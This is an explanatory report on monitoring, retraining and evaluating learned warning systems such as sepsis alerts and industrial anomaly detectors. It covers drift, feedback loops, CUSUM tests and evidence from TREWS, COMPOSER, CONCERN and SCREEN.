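Hospital records can change even when the patients do not. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that has learned to associate lactate test orders with sepsis, because doctors order the test when they suspect sepsis. If a new policy requires the test more often, an order becomes weaker evidence of sepsis and the model gets worse. New coding conventions can have a similar effect, according to *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*.

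### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

In spring 2020, hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model on COVID-19 patients, a group it had never been trained on. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the records by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

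The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that date to 21% three weeks after it. The hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the number of patients had fallen by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many.

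Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the increase may have been justified. But the researchers note that even a correct alert could lead to the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

### When staff act on the alarms

A detector that works changes the data used to retrain it. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with fast breathing deteriorate without early treatment. A detector raises an alarm for all 100, staff treat them early, and only 10 deteriorate. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version estimates the risk from fast breathing at 10%. With an alarm threshold of 20%, it raises no alarm, staff stop treating these patients early, and 40 in 100 deteriorate again.

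Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated such effects using records of 130,000 critical-care admissions and models that predict death or kidney injury in the first five days, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Gotkine (2023) reports in *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* that, with sensitivity held at 90%, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is 100% minus the false-alarm rate, so the loss means more false alarms.

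Models can also spoil one another's data. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports losses of 8% to 15% for a model introduced after another was already in use, and 1% to 28% for models introduced together. These figures depend on how often the simulated staff acted and how well their treatment worked, since a model that everyone ignores does not change the data.

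In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track the patients affected by a model's predictions. Developers could then analyse those patients separately before retraining. Plants need the same kind of record for maintenance. If technicians replace every pump that vibrates, the data will show vibration without failures, and a model trained to predict failures may learn that vibration is harmless.

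Acting on predictions can also make a bad model look good. If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model expects to die, more of those patients will die, and the predictions will seem correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm patients and still rank them accurately by risk after its introduction. It also shows that if a model's predicted risks match the real ones both before and after its introduction, the model is useless for decisions, because it has not changed any outcomes. A hospital therefore can't treat steady accuracy as proof that a model helps patients, or a fall in precision as proof that it has failed.

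### What to check each week

Input checks come first because input problems are usually the easiest to fix. Software can check every hour that each signal has arrived, that units and file formats are unchanged, and that no sensor has repeated the same value for too long. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports a computer scientist's account of a hospital laboratory system whose wrong results went unnoticed for six months, until a researcher said that the data made no sense. Comparing each month's average results with the previous year's might have caught the error.

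The next check compares the number of alarms with the false-alarm budget. If a plant expects three false alarms a week and they arrive independently, about one week in 84 will have eight or more, so eight alarms are a good reason to investigate. Two weeks without any alarms are also a good reason, because that would happen by chance only about once in 400 two-week periods and may mean the detector has lost its connection.

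Staff also need to review a random sample of alarms, perhaps 20 a month, and look for events the detector missed. A hospital can review each unplanned transfer to intensive care that had no prior alarm. A plant can list faults technicians found first, but it will have few or no attacks to review, so its engineers can add the same set of false readings to a copy of the live data every three months. This check would probably have exposed the lost detection at SWaT, which the alarm counts did not show.

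*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes tests for changes in the data from tests for worse performance. Data can change without harming the detector, and performance tests need confirmed outcomes, which are scarce. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that in four clinical systems in use, the match between predicted and actual risks worsened earlier and more consistently than the ranking of patients by risk. A hospital that tracks only ranking may therefore notice the problem late.

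### A drift test on the COVID-19 alerts

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from the usual level until they are too large to be chance. Each week's value is first converted to $z$, the number of standard deviations above the old average. The sum is then

$$C_i=\max(0,\;C_{i-1}+z_i-k)$$

The constant $k$ is usually half the shift one wants to detect quickly, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. A $k$ of 0.5 is therefore meant for detecting a shift of one standard deviation. The test signals drift when the sum exceeds a limit, which JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls the decision interval. A limit of 5 is common.

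In Wong and colleagues' weekly figures, for example, an average of 9.03% of patients set off an alert each day in the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points between weeks.

| Week beginning | Patients with an alert | $z$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 9.4% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Day 7 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Day 14 | 15.2% | 14.3 | 17.2 |

The sum passes 5 in the third week, so the hospitals would have had a signal on day 21. The same test on the number of alerts, instead of the share of patients, signals a week later because falling patient numbers initially hid the change. Complaints from Michigan's nurses led the hospital to stop the alerts between days 21 and 28, so the better test would have signaled at most a week earlier. A single hospital's figures would also be noisier than these.

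A simpler rule, which signals when a single week's figure is three standard deviations above average, would have signaled a week sooner here. CUSUM is better for small, lasting shifts. If the share of patients with alerts rose by just 0.43 points and stayed there, CUSUM would take about 10 weeks on average to signal, and the simpler rule about 44. Both estimates assume the usual level is known, but eight weeks is a short time to estimate it.

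### Drift or attack?

A drift test can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate change if both produce the same readings. For example, a flow meter's readings may rise by 3% because a technician recalibrated it or because an attacker added 3% to them.

A maintenance log can show a recalibration, but it should be kept on a system that people with access to the plant's controllers can't edit. In a hospital, a repeat blood test can often show whether the patients have changed or the laboratory analyser is faulty.

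### How retraining can hide a fault

According to *When to Retrain* (2026), the usual industrial practice is to retrain the model regularly and keep the old one running until the new one is ready. This works if the new data are normal, but *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that retraining on corrupted data fits the model to the corruption.

Retraining a detector on a regular schedule can hide a slow fault, even without an attacker. Suppose a level sensor's error grows by 1 mm a day, and the detector raises an alarm when the reading is 50 mm from normal. If the definition of normal is fixed, the alarm sounds after about 50 days. If the detector retrains every night on the last 30 days of readings, its definition of normal is never more than about 16 mm behind the current reading. After a year, the reading is wrong by 365 mm and the detector has raised no alarm.

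### Deciding what to update

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide whether a detector needs an update and which part of it to change. The study used saved prediction errors, or similar measures of deviation, from 15 combinations of five detectors and three test recordings. The recordings were SWaT, WADI and HAI, which comes from another industrial testbed.

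Their workflow asks three questions in order. Does the detector's record of normal errors, which they call the reference, still fit? Do attacks stand out from normal operation? Does the alarm rule make good use of the difference? To compare detectors, they calculate

$$e_t=\tfrac{1}{2}(r_t-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(r_t-\mu)$$

Here $r_t$ contains the $p$ errors at time $t$, $\mu$ gives their normal averages, and $\Sigma$ describes how they normally vary, individually and together. An error of 0.3 in a signal that normally varies by 0.1 gives 4.5, while the same error in a signal that varies by 0.3 gives 0.5. If the reference fits, $e_t$ averages $p/2$.

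Answering the first question requires no labelled attacks. Shi and colleagues take the median of $e_t$ in each hour, divide it by $p/2$, and take the median over all the hours. They keep the reference if the result is below 3 and consider an update if it is above 10. All five detectors scored about 1 or less on HAI, but three scored over 20 million on WADI.

The team then tried refitting the reference every hour, using 12 hours of recent data, and paused the refitting while alarms were unusually frequent. The table shows how often a random attack reading scored higher than a random normal one. The team had used three combinations to help set the limits of 3 and 10, so the last column leaves them out.

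| Policy | All 15 combinations | Other 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 75.1% | 75.9% |
| Always update | 75.9% | 74.7% |
| Update only if the check recommends it | 80.9% | 80.5% |

All eight combinations with a suitable reference got worse after updating. Of the seven that the check had marked for an update, four improved. The other three were on SWaT, where one attack lasts ten hours and can fill most of a 12-hour window. For the GDN detector there, hourly updates lowered the figure from 81.4% to 77.1% because the attack looked partly normal against the new reference. Pausing updates while alarms were frequent brought it back to 80.2%, but this did not help every detector.

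Moving only the alarm threshold sometimes works better than updating the detector's reference. A detector called NSIBF still ranked SWaT's attacks well, but with its old threshold it flagged about 80% of normal readings. Moving the threshold cut this to 3.3%, and the detector caught 71.1% of attack readings. When the reference was updated instead, it flagged 4.7% of normal readings and caught 40.2% of attack readings. GeCo, the one detector that derives explicit process models from normal data, hardly had this problem on SWaT, where it flagged only 1.3% of normal readings. It did much worse on WADI, where it ranked readings correctly 67.5% of the time.

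Better predictions did not guarantee better detection either. On HAI, an addition to GDN cut its prediction error on normal data by 27.3%. GDN's average precision across thresholds fell from 57.3% to 45.2% when the team refitted the reference, but rose to 59.3% when they kept the old one. A vendor who reports only a lower prediction error after an update therefore leaves out what the owner most needs to know, which is whether detection improved.

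The check used each whole recording, including parts that an owner would not yet have seen, so it still needs a version that works on live data. A long attack can also push the check's result above 10 and trigger an update that would hide the attack. In a small trial on NoBOOM's chemical recordings, only 5 of the 17 recommended updates helped.

### Three responses to drift

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* proposes that software should retrain only if the evidence passes three checks, and should otherwise alert a person. Each retrained model then goes through a two-stage trial, and the old model returns if the new one fails. In a plant, the new version could run silently beside the old one for a month and face the same injected faults. A medical manufacturer would also have to stay within any change plan the FDA had authorised.

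The trial must include real or injected events. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, cites evidence that the results of continuous retraining depend on which samples people label and how they label them. As with EDF's forecast checker, labels based only on alarms would leave out any events the old model missed.

### Working without the detector

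Staff can switch off a bad detector quickly only if other monitoring is still running. Conventional limit alarms should stay in place, with their own sensors where possible, and engineers should not widen the limits on the grounds that the learned detector seems to make them unnecessary. A hospital that introduces wearable patches needs to keep enough of its regular nursing rounds for nurses to notice a sick patient without the patches.

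The owner also has to decide in advance when to switch the detector off, as CISA and ASD's ACSC advise. For the plant with a budget of three false alarms a week, the rule might be to switch it off after eight alarms in a week without a known cause, a failed injection test, or the loss of any sensor it needs. The rule should name someone on every shift who may apply it. Wong and colleagues describe no such rule at Michigan, where the alerts stopped after complaints. They conclude that health systems need to be able to assess and disable such alerts quickly. When the detector is off, the screen should show this, because operators could otherwise take the lack of alarms to mean that the plant is healthy.

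Staff can lose the skills this plan relies on. Suppose six operators share 12 equipment faults a year, so each handles two. If the detector warns early of ten of them, each operator handles a fault without help only about once in three years. Those faults are also likely to be harder than average, because the detector missed them.

Regular practice is one remedy. Operators could work one shift a month with the learned alarms hidden, while a supervisor watches the alarms in case of a real event. Nurses could count breathing by hand on one round a week and compare the count with the patch's reading, which would also check the sensor.

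### Can a simpler component overrule the detector?

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a learned component that nobody can fully verify. A simple component that they have checked thoroughly monitors the learned one and takes control before it can do harm. Suppose a neural network controls the pump in the earlier tank example, where the water falls by 20 mm a minute. The level must not drop below 200 mm, and a backup controller needs up to five minutes to stop the pump. The water could fall by 100 mm in that time, so the checked component has to take over at 300 mm. Above that level, the network can control the pump without restriction, and engineers don't need to understand how it works.

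This argument applies only in part to a detector that just advises, because its output doesn't move a pump or a valve. A checked rule can still sound an alarm when the detector is silent. A limit alarm does this, though it adds false alarms of its own. Letting the rule cancel the detector's alarms would be a mistake, because the owner bought the detector to find problems that simple rules miss. An exception is a known input failure, such as an unplugged sensor, when the screen should report that the detector is unavailable.

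Runtime assurance applies fully when an alarm triggers an action automatically. A plant might let a detector slow a pump but require an independent pressure reading before an emergency shutdown. That reading needs to come from a sensor the detector doesn't use, since one falsified reading could otherwise mislead both the detector and the check.

### What hospitals and utilities monitor

In a 2025 national survey, 70% of American hospitals said they used AI to predict inpatients' risks (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The 2024 survey was the first to ask whether hospitals checked models already in use. ONC, the US government's health-technology office, reports that 79% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most.

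These figures may be optimistic because hospitals reported on themselves and only about half of those invited took part. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that nonresponding hospitals were more often small, rural and independent. Both analyses adjust for such differences, but they can't adjust for a hospital's reasons for not responding.

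A hospital could also truthfully say in the survey that it monitored its models if it checked them only once a year. Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other experts and found no example of a well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals. One chief medical informatics officer said that five years earlier they had monitored nothing, and had then started with a yearly check.

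The two sources also differ on who should do the work. In ONC's report, 74% of hospitals name more than one body as accountable for evaluation, and ONC compares this to the overlapping checks that banks use for their financial models. Owens and colleagues found that when several professions share a model, none of them may be responsible for essential maintenance. They add that hospitals have a reason not to look closely for harm, because hospitals are not always liable for harm they did not know about.

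No comparable survey of utilities seems to exist. Dragos' figure for network monitoring does not show how many owners check that a learned detector still works.

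## Where such detectors were adopted, what persuaded people and did it help?

Monitoring can show whether a detector still works as well as it did when it went live, but not whether it helps anyone. A few hospital groups have tried to measure the benefit by counting deaths. The best evidence that a learned warning system helps comes from a randomised trial in the north-eastern United States. The other hospital studies are harder to interpret than their headline results suggest, and there seems to be no comparable trial in a plant or power grid.

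### Four hospital systems

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, is a machine-learning model that looks for sepsis in patients' records. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it screened 469,419 visits at five hospitals over two years and raised 31,591 alerts, or about nine a day per hospital. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated.

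*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that also predicts sepsis but is designed to abstain when a patient's data look unfamiliar. It uses conformal methods to identify such patients, labels them "indeterminate" and makes no prediction, whereas a plant detector uses these methods to raise an alarm when data are unfamiliar. Abstaining makes a mistyped blood pressure less likely to set off an alert, but a patient who really is unusual may get no alert either.

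The University of California San Diego introduced the sepsis prediction model COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, report an average of 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. When a nurse opened the patient's chart, the alert appeared with the main reasons for it. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without answering.

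The third system, CONCERN, is trained to detect signs of worry in nurses' records, since a nurse who is worried about a patient often takes more measurements and writes more notes than the rules require. Doctors and nurses see a green, yellow or red icon on their patient list, which is updated every hour and doesn't interrupt them. A doctor can learn from the icon that a nurse is worried, whereas the Epic Sepsis Model partly reflected doctors' own suspicions.

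Instead of a learned model, the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia tested a simple rule that any nurse could check by hand. The rule triggered an alert if a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state.

| | TREWS | COMPOSER | CONCERN | SCREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Learned | Learned | Learned | Simple rule |
| Comparison | Confirmed and unconfirmed alerts | Before and after | Randomly chosen units | Wards that started in random order |
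| Size | 469,419 visits screened | 6,217 patients with sepsis | 60,893 hospital stays | 60,055 ward admissions |
| Alarm load | About 9 a day per hospital | About 4 a day per department | An icon, no interruption | Alerts for 14.6% of patients |
| Response | 89% evaluated | 94% answered | No answer required | Nurses acknowledged 73% |
| Deaths | Fewer after confirmed alerts | 9.5%, against 11.4% expected | 0.55%, against 0.95% | 3.2%, against 3.1% before adjustment |

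The death rates are not comparable across columns. For example, COMPOSER's rates include only patients with sepsis, while CONCERN's include nearly everyone on the units but not patients who had asked not to be resuscitated.

### Were the answered alarms about different patients?

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied outcomes after hospitals introduced TREWS. According to Boussina and colleagues' summary, patients had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, but it was not randomised. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and they may have confirmed them sooner for patients who would have done better anyway.

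An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis set off an alert. Half have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and the other half have several illnesses that hide the sepsis and a 20% risk. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the hidden ones, but the alert doesn't change any patient's risk of death.

| | Obvious cases | Hidden cases | Deaths | Mortality |
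|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly confirmed | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Not quickly confirmed | 100 | 300 | 70 | 17.5% |

Mortality is 4.2 percentage points lower among the confirmed patients, even though the alert prevented no deaths. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as blood pressure, but probably not for how puzzling a patient looked at the bedside. Short staffing can bias the comparison in the same way, because nurses and doctors on a short-staffed ward may answer alerts late and also give worse care. If clinicians instead rush to the sickest patients, the bias can reverse, and quick confirmation will be associated with more deaths.

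The San Diego team made a similar comparison with antibiotics. For an 80-year-old man with given test results, their model predicted antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse notified a doctor, and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Nurses presumably notified doctors about the patients who looked infected, and doctors would have treated many of those patients sooner even without an alert.

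### What else changed in San Diego?

The main COMPOSER result comes from comparing all patients with sepsis before and after COMPOSER was introduced, so it doesn't depend on which alerts the nurses answered. In the five months afterwards, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to the previous 23 months predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, so Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived.

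Mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% before COMPOSER to 9.5% after, which could easily be chance with 1,152 patients in the later period. The rest of the 1.9-point effect comes from the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. There is good reason to expect a rise, since the later period ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes are worse in winter, but the result depends heavily on the statistical model. The model's 95% interval for mortality without COMPOSER was 9.8% to 13.0%, and its lower end is only just above the observed 9.5%.

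The number of alerts is also hard to reconcile with 22 lives saved. At 235 a month, nurses got about 1,120 alerts during the study. Earlier tests had put precision at 20%, which would make about 225 of those alerts true. If these patients had the predicted 11.4% mortality, about 26 of them would have died without COMPOSER, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to save 22 lives. Precision may have been higher in practice, or the alerted patients may have been sicker than average. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis, in which case some of the benefit came from the training and attention around the model.

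The alerts could also have changed which patients counted as septic. The team counted patients only if doctors had ordered blood cultures and given at least four days of antibiotics, and alerts can prompt both. The number of patients who met this definition rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. If the extra patients were only mildly ill, they would lower the death rate without anyone being saved. But winter infections could also explain the rise, and the patients' average severity did not change, so the extra patients are probably not the main reason for the lower death rate.

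Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, which serves many patients with little access to care elsewhere. The team had no comparison group from the same months, and did not study how the alerts affected patients without sepsis, who might have received unnecessary antibiotics.

### Random assignment, with a pandemic in the middle

The SCREEN researchers, led by Yaseen Arabi, used a stepped-wedge design, switching on the alerts in a few wards at a time, in random order. The same rule ran silently in each ward until its turn came. Every ward eventually gets the alerts under this design, but observations with alerts mostly come later than those without.

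The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the COVID-19 pandemic complicated the comparison. Critical Care Reviews reports that 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. Before adjustment, mortality was about the same in both groups. After adjustment for the time period and other differences, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

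Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that the trial should not lead hospitals to change their systems, because the unadjusted death rates show no benefit and any benefit is tiny. The unadjusted rates are weaker evidence than they seem. An alert that helped could still produce equal death rates if the alert group had more patients with COVID-19. Equal rates could also mean that the alert was useless and the adjustment overestimated the harm done by the pandemic.

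Screened patients had more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, started dialysis more often and had more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment. Sensible Medicine attributes these increases to overtreatment. That may be the cause, but the increases come from the same before-and-after comparison as the lower mortality, so it would be inconsistent to accept them while dismissing the lower mortality.

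The trial also tested more than the alert. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers trained ward clinicians in how to respond, and the hospitals expected staff to acknowledge and document each alert. A hospital that installed only the alert might get a different result.

### The strongest result

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems, half to show the CONCERN icon and half to continue as usual. The two groups ran at the same time, so the pandemic affected both. There were 181 deaths in the CONCERN group and 265 in the other, although the CONCERN group was larger. NEJM Journal Watch calculates that there was one fewer death for every 250 patients.

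That figure is unadjusted and may be somewhat too favourable. By chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive-care units and the CONCERN group had nine, and intensive-care patients are more likely to die. In the main analysis, which adjusted for this, the risk of death was still 36% lower in the CONCERN group (confidence interval 22% to 47%).

How the team counted deaths raises another doubt. In the preprint, a death counted only if it was the patient's first serious event, so a patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there would count as a transfer. Such transfers were more common with CONCERN. At the other group's rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers, but it had 181 and 505. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, the CONCERN group would still have had about 75 fewer deaths than expected, assuming the other transferred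 patients did equally well in both groups.

The extra transfers might be part of how the system works, since earlier intensive care can save patients. The trial can't confirm that, because it didn't compare different responses to the icon. The average stay was shorter, at 6.6 days compared with 7.2. The preprint reports an 11.2% reduction, but its averages give 8.6%.

Commercial interests are fairly limited in the CONCERN trial. A US government institute paid for it, and one researcher, David Bates, declared that he had received fees from or held shares in several health-technology companies outside the trial. The researchers treat the algorithm as intellectual property and don't share it, so other hospitals can't test it without their cooperation. In San Diego, all four researchers who wrote the original COMPOSER paper also helped evaluate the system. Developers have a stake in the result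 even when no company is involved, though they can still evaluate their system honestly. A before-and-after study also leaves them more choices in the analysis than a randomised trial does.

### An accurate score can change nothing

Another randomised trial, MARS-ED, tested a learned risk score in the emergency department of Maastricht University Medical Center+. ReachMD reports that the score ranked patients correctly by risk 84% of the time, but changed the treatment plan of only one of the 644 patients whose doctors saw it. This may be because doctors saw the score after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan. A subgroup of clinicians rated the score as adding little value.

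The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies looked at what happened after staff started using a machine-learning alert. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. Two of the three reported better patient outcomes. Those two appear to be the TREWS and COMPOSER studies, neither of which was randomised.

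*Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, an editorial on the San Diego study, notes that few models that reach randomised trials have shown meaningful benefits for patients. CONCERN is therefore an exception, and a hospital shouldn't assume its own system will do as well just because both use machine learning.

### What won staff over?

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. The San Diego nurses answered 94% of COMPOSER's. Opacity can't explain this gap, because COMPOSER is a neural network and the first version of Epic's model was a weighted sum. Staff also didn't respond most to the simplest rule, the one used in SCREEN, where nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered one and doctors for 72%.

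These percentages measure different things, however. A San Diego nurse who clicked "no infection suspected" counted as having answered the alert. In SCREEN, acknowledging an alert did not necessarily lead to treatment. Only 14% of patients with an alert had a lactate test, which helps to assess sepsis, within 12 hours, compared with 10% when alerts were not visible. The share given intravenous fluids rose from 7% to 14%, a clearer sign that staff acted on the alerts.

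Before the launch in San Diego, the team surveyed nurses about their needs, held training sessions and changed the alert in response to comments. Doctors reviewed its predictions in a silent trial, and the developers adjusted the algorithm. The alerts went to nurses because, in the researchers' experience, emergency doctors have up to 20 patients at once and may not open the right chart in time. The hospital did all of this together, so nobody can say which part mattered.

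After feedback from clinicians, the TREWS developers delayed the alert at one hospital until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This shortens the warning, but the clinician can see something wrong when the alert arrives. The change fits the earlier argument that people trust an alarm more easily if they can check it. But *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* does not compare response rates before and after the change, so we can only guess how the delay affected trust.

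*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it, but acknowledges that TREWS and Epic's model also differ in their training data, targets and institutional support. A physician quoted in AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* thinks clinicians responded because they came to trust the alerts. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why they came to trust them. The local champions at Duke Health are another plausible cause, but nobody has isolated the effect of any of these factors.

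There is somewhat better evidence that low alarm numbers helped persuade staff, since the studies of monitor alarms linked more frequent false alarms to slower responses. COMPOSER's precision is only about 20%, but a nurse who receives fewer than two alerts a month loses little time to the false ones. The low number of alerts might matter more to staff than precision. A hospital with ten times as many alerts at the same precision should not expect the same response from staff.

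Explanations are the hardest factor to judge. COMPOSER displayed the main reasons for its warnings, and CONCERN let staff open a screen with details of the prediction. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that this transparency may help doctors accept a nurse's concern before the vital signs change. But neither study had a group that saw the warning without the reasons. A hospital could test whether the reasons help by showing them on randomly chosen wards and hiding them on others.

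The registered design of another trial, SEPTIC, shows how to separate such factors. According to Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, it assigns 25,668 patients to four groups in a factorial design, which can compare alerting nurses, prescribing clinicians, both or neither. SEPTIC uses a simple rule, but the same approach would work for a learned detector and its explanations.

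### Plants and grids have adoption without outcomes

There is much less evidence from industry. The Cincinnati water pilot and EDF's forecast checker show that people will work with such systems, but neither included a comparison group, so they can't show how much damage or downtime the alerts prevented. There is even less evidence from the grid, where published work on learned models mostly uses simulations.

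A useful field report from a plant would give the number of alarms, the hours staff spent on all of them, the number that led to a real finding, and how staff would have found each problem without the detector. Suppose a vendor claims that its detector saved a $200,000 pump by noticing a worn bearing. The claim is much more convincing if the next inspection was six months away than if a technician was due to inspect the pump the next morning, in which case the detector may have saved nothing. A reported saving without this information should count as a vendor's claim, not a measured benefit.

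A trial of attack detectors would need far more plants than most owners have. For two equally large groups, a standard approximation gives the total number of harmful events needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

$$D \approx \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln R)^2}$$

Here $R$ is the rate of harmful events with the detector divided by the rate without it. If the detector halves the rate, $R$ is 0.5 and the trial needs about 65 events. Suppose each plant has one attack a year and one attack in ten would cause damage without the detector. The two groups would then average 0.075 damaging attacks per plant per year, so the trial would need about 870 plant-years, for example 174 plants followed for five years.

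Even that is optimistic, because plants that share a vendor or a controller may be attacked together. Similarly, the outcomes of hospital patients on the same ward may be related. The SCREEN researchers planned for 65,250 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 3.13% to 2.46%. By this formula, about 19,000 would be enough if each patient were independent.

Equipment faults are easier to study. If a plant has 50 faults a year and ten of them cause an unplanned stop, about nine plant-years of data could show the benefit of a detector that halved the stops. An owner with several similar production lines could copy SCREEN's design by running the detector silently on all of them, then showing operators its alarms one line at a time, in random order. The owner could then compare stops and staff time between lines with visible alarms and lines without them.

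Owners can use drills to measure how operators respond to attacks. Suppose operators take an average of 30 minutes to find the cause without the detector and 20 with it, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes in both cases. About 36 drills with the detector and 36 without it would have an 80% chance of showing the difference. One plant could run that many in a year or two, although the result would apply only to attacks like the ones it staged.
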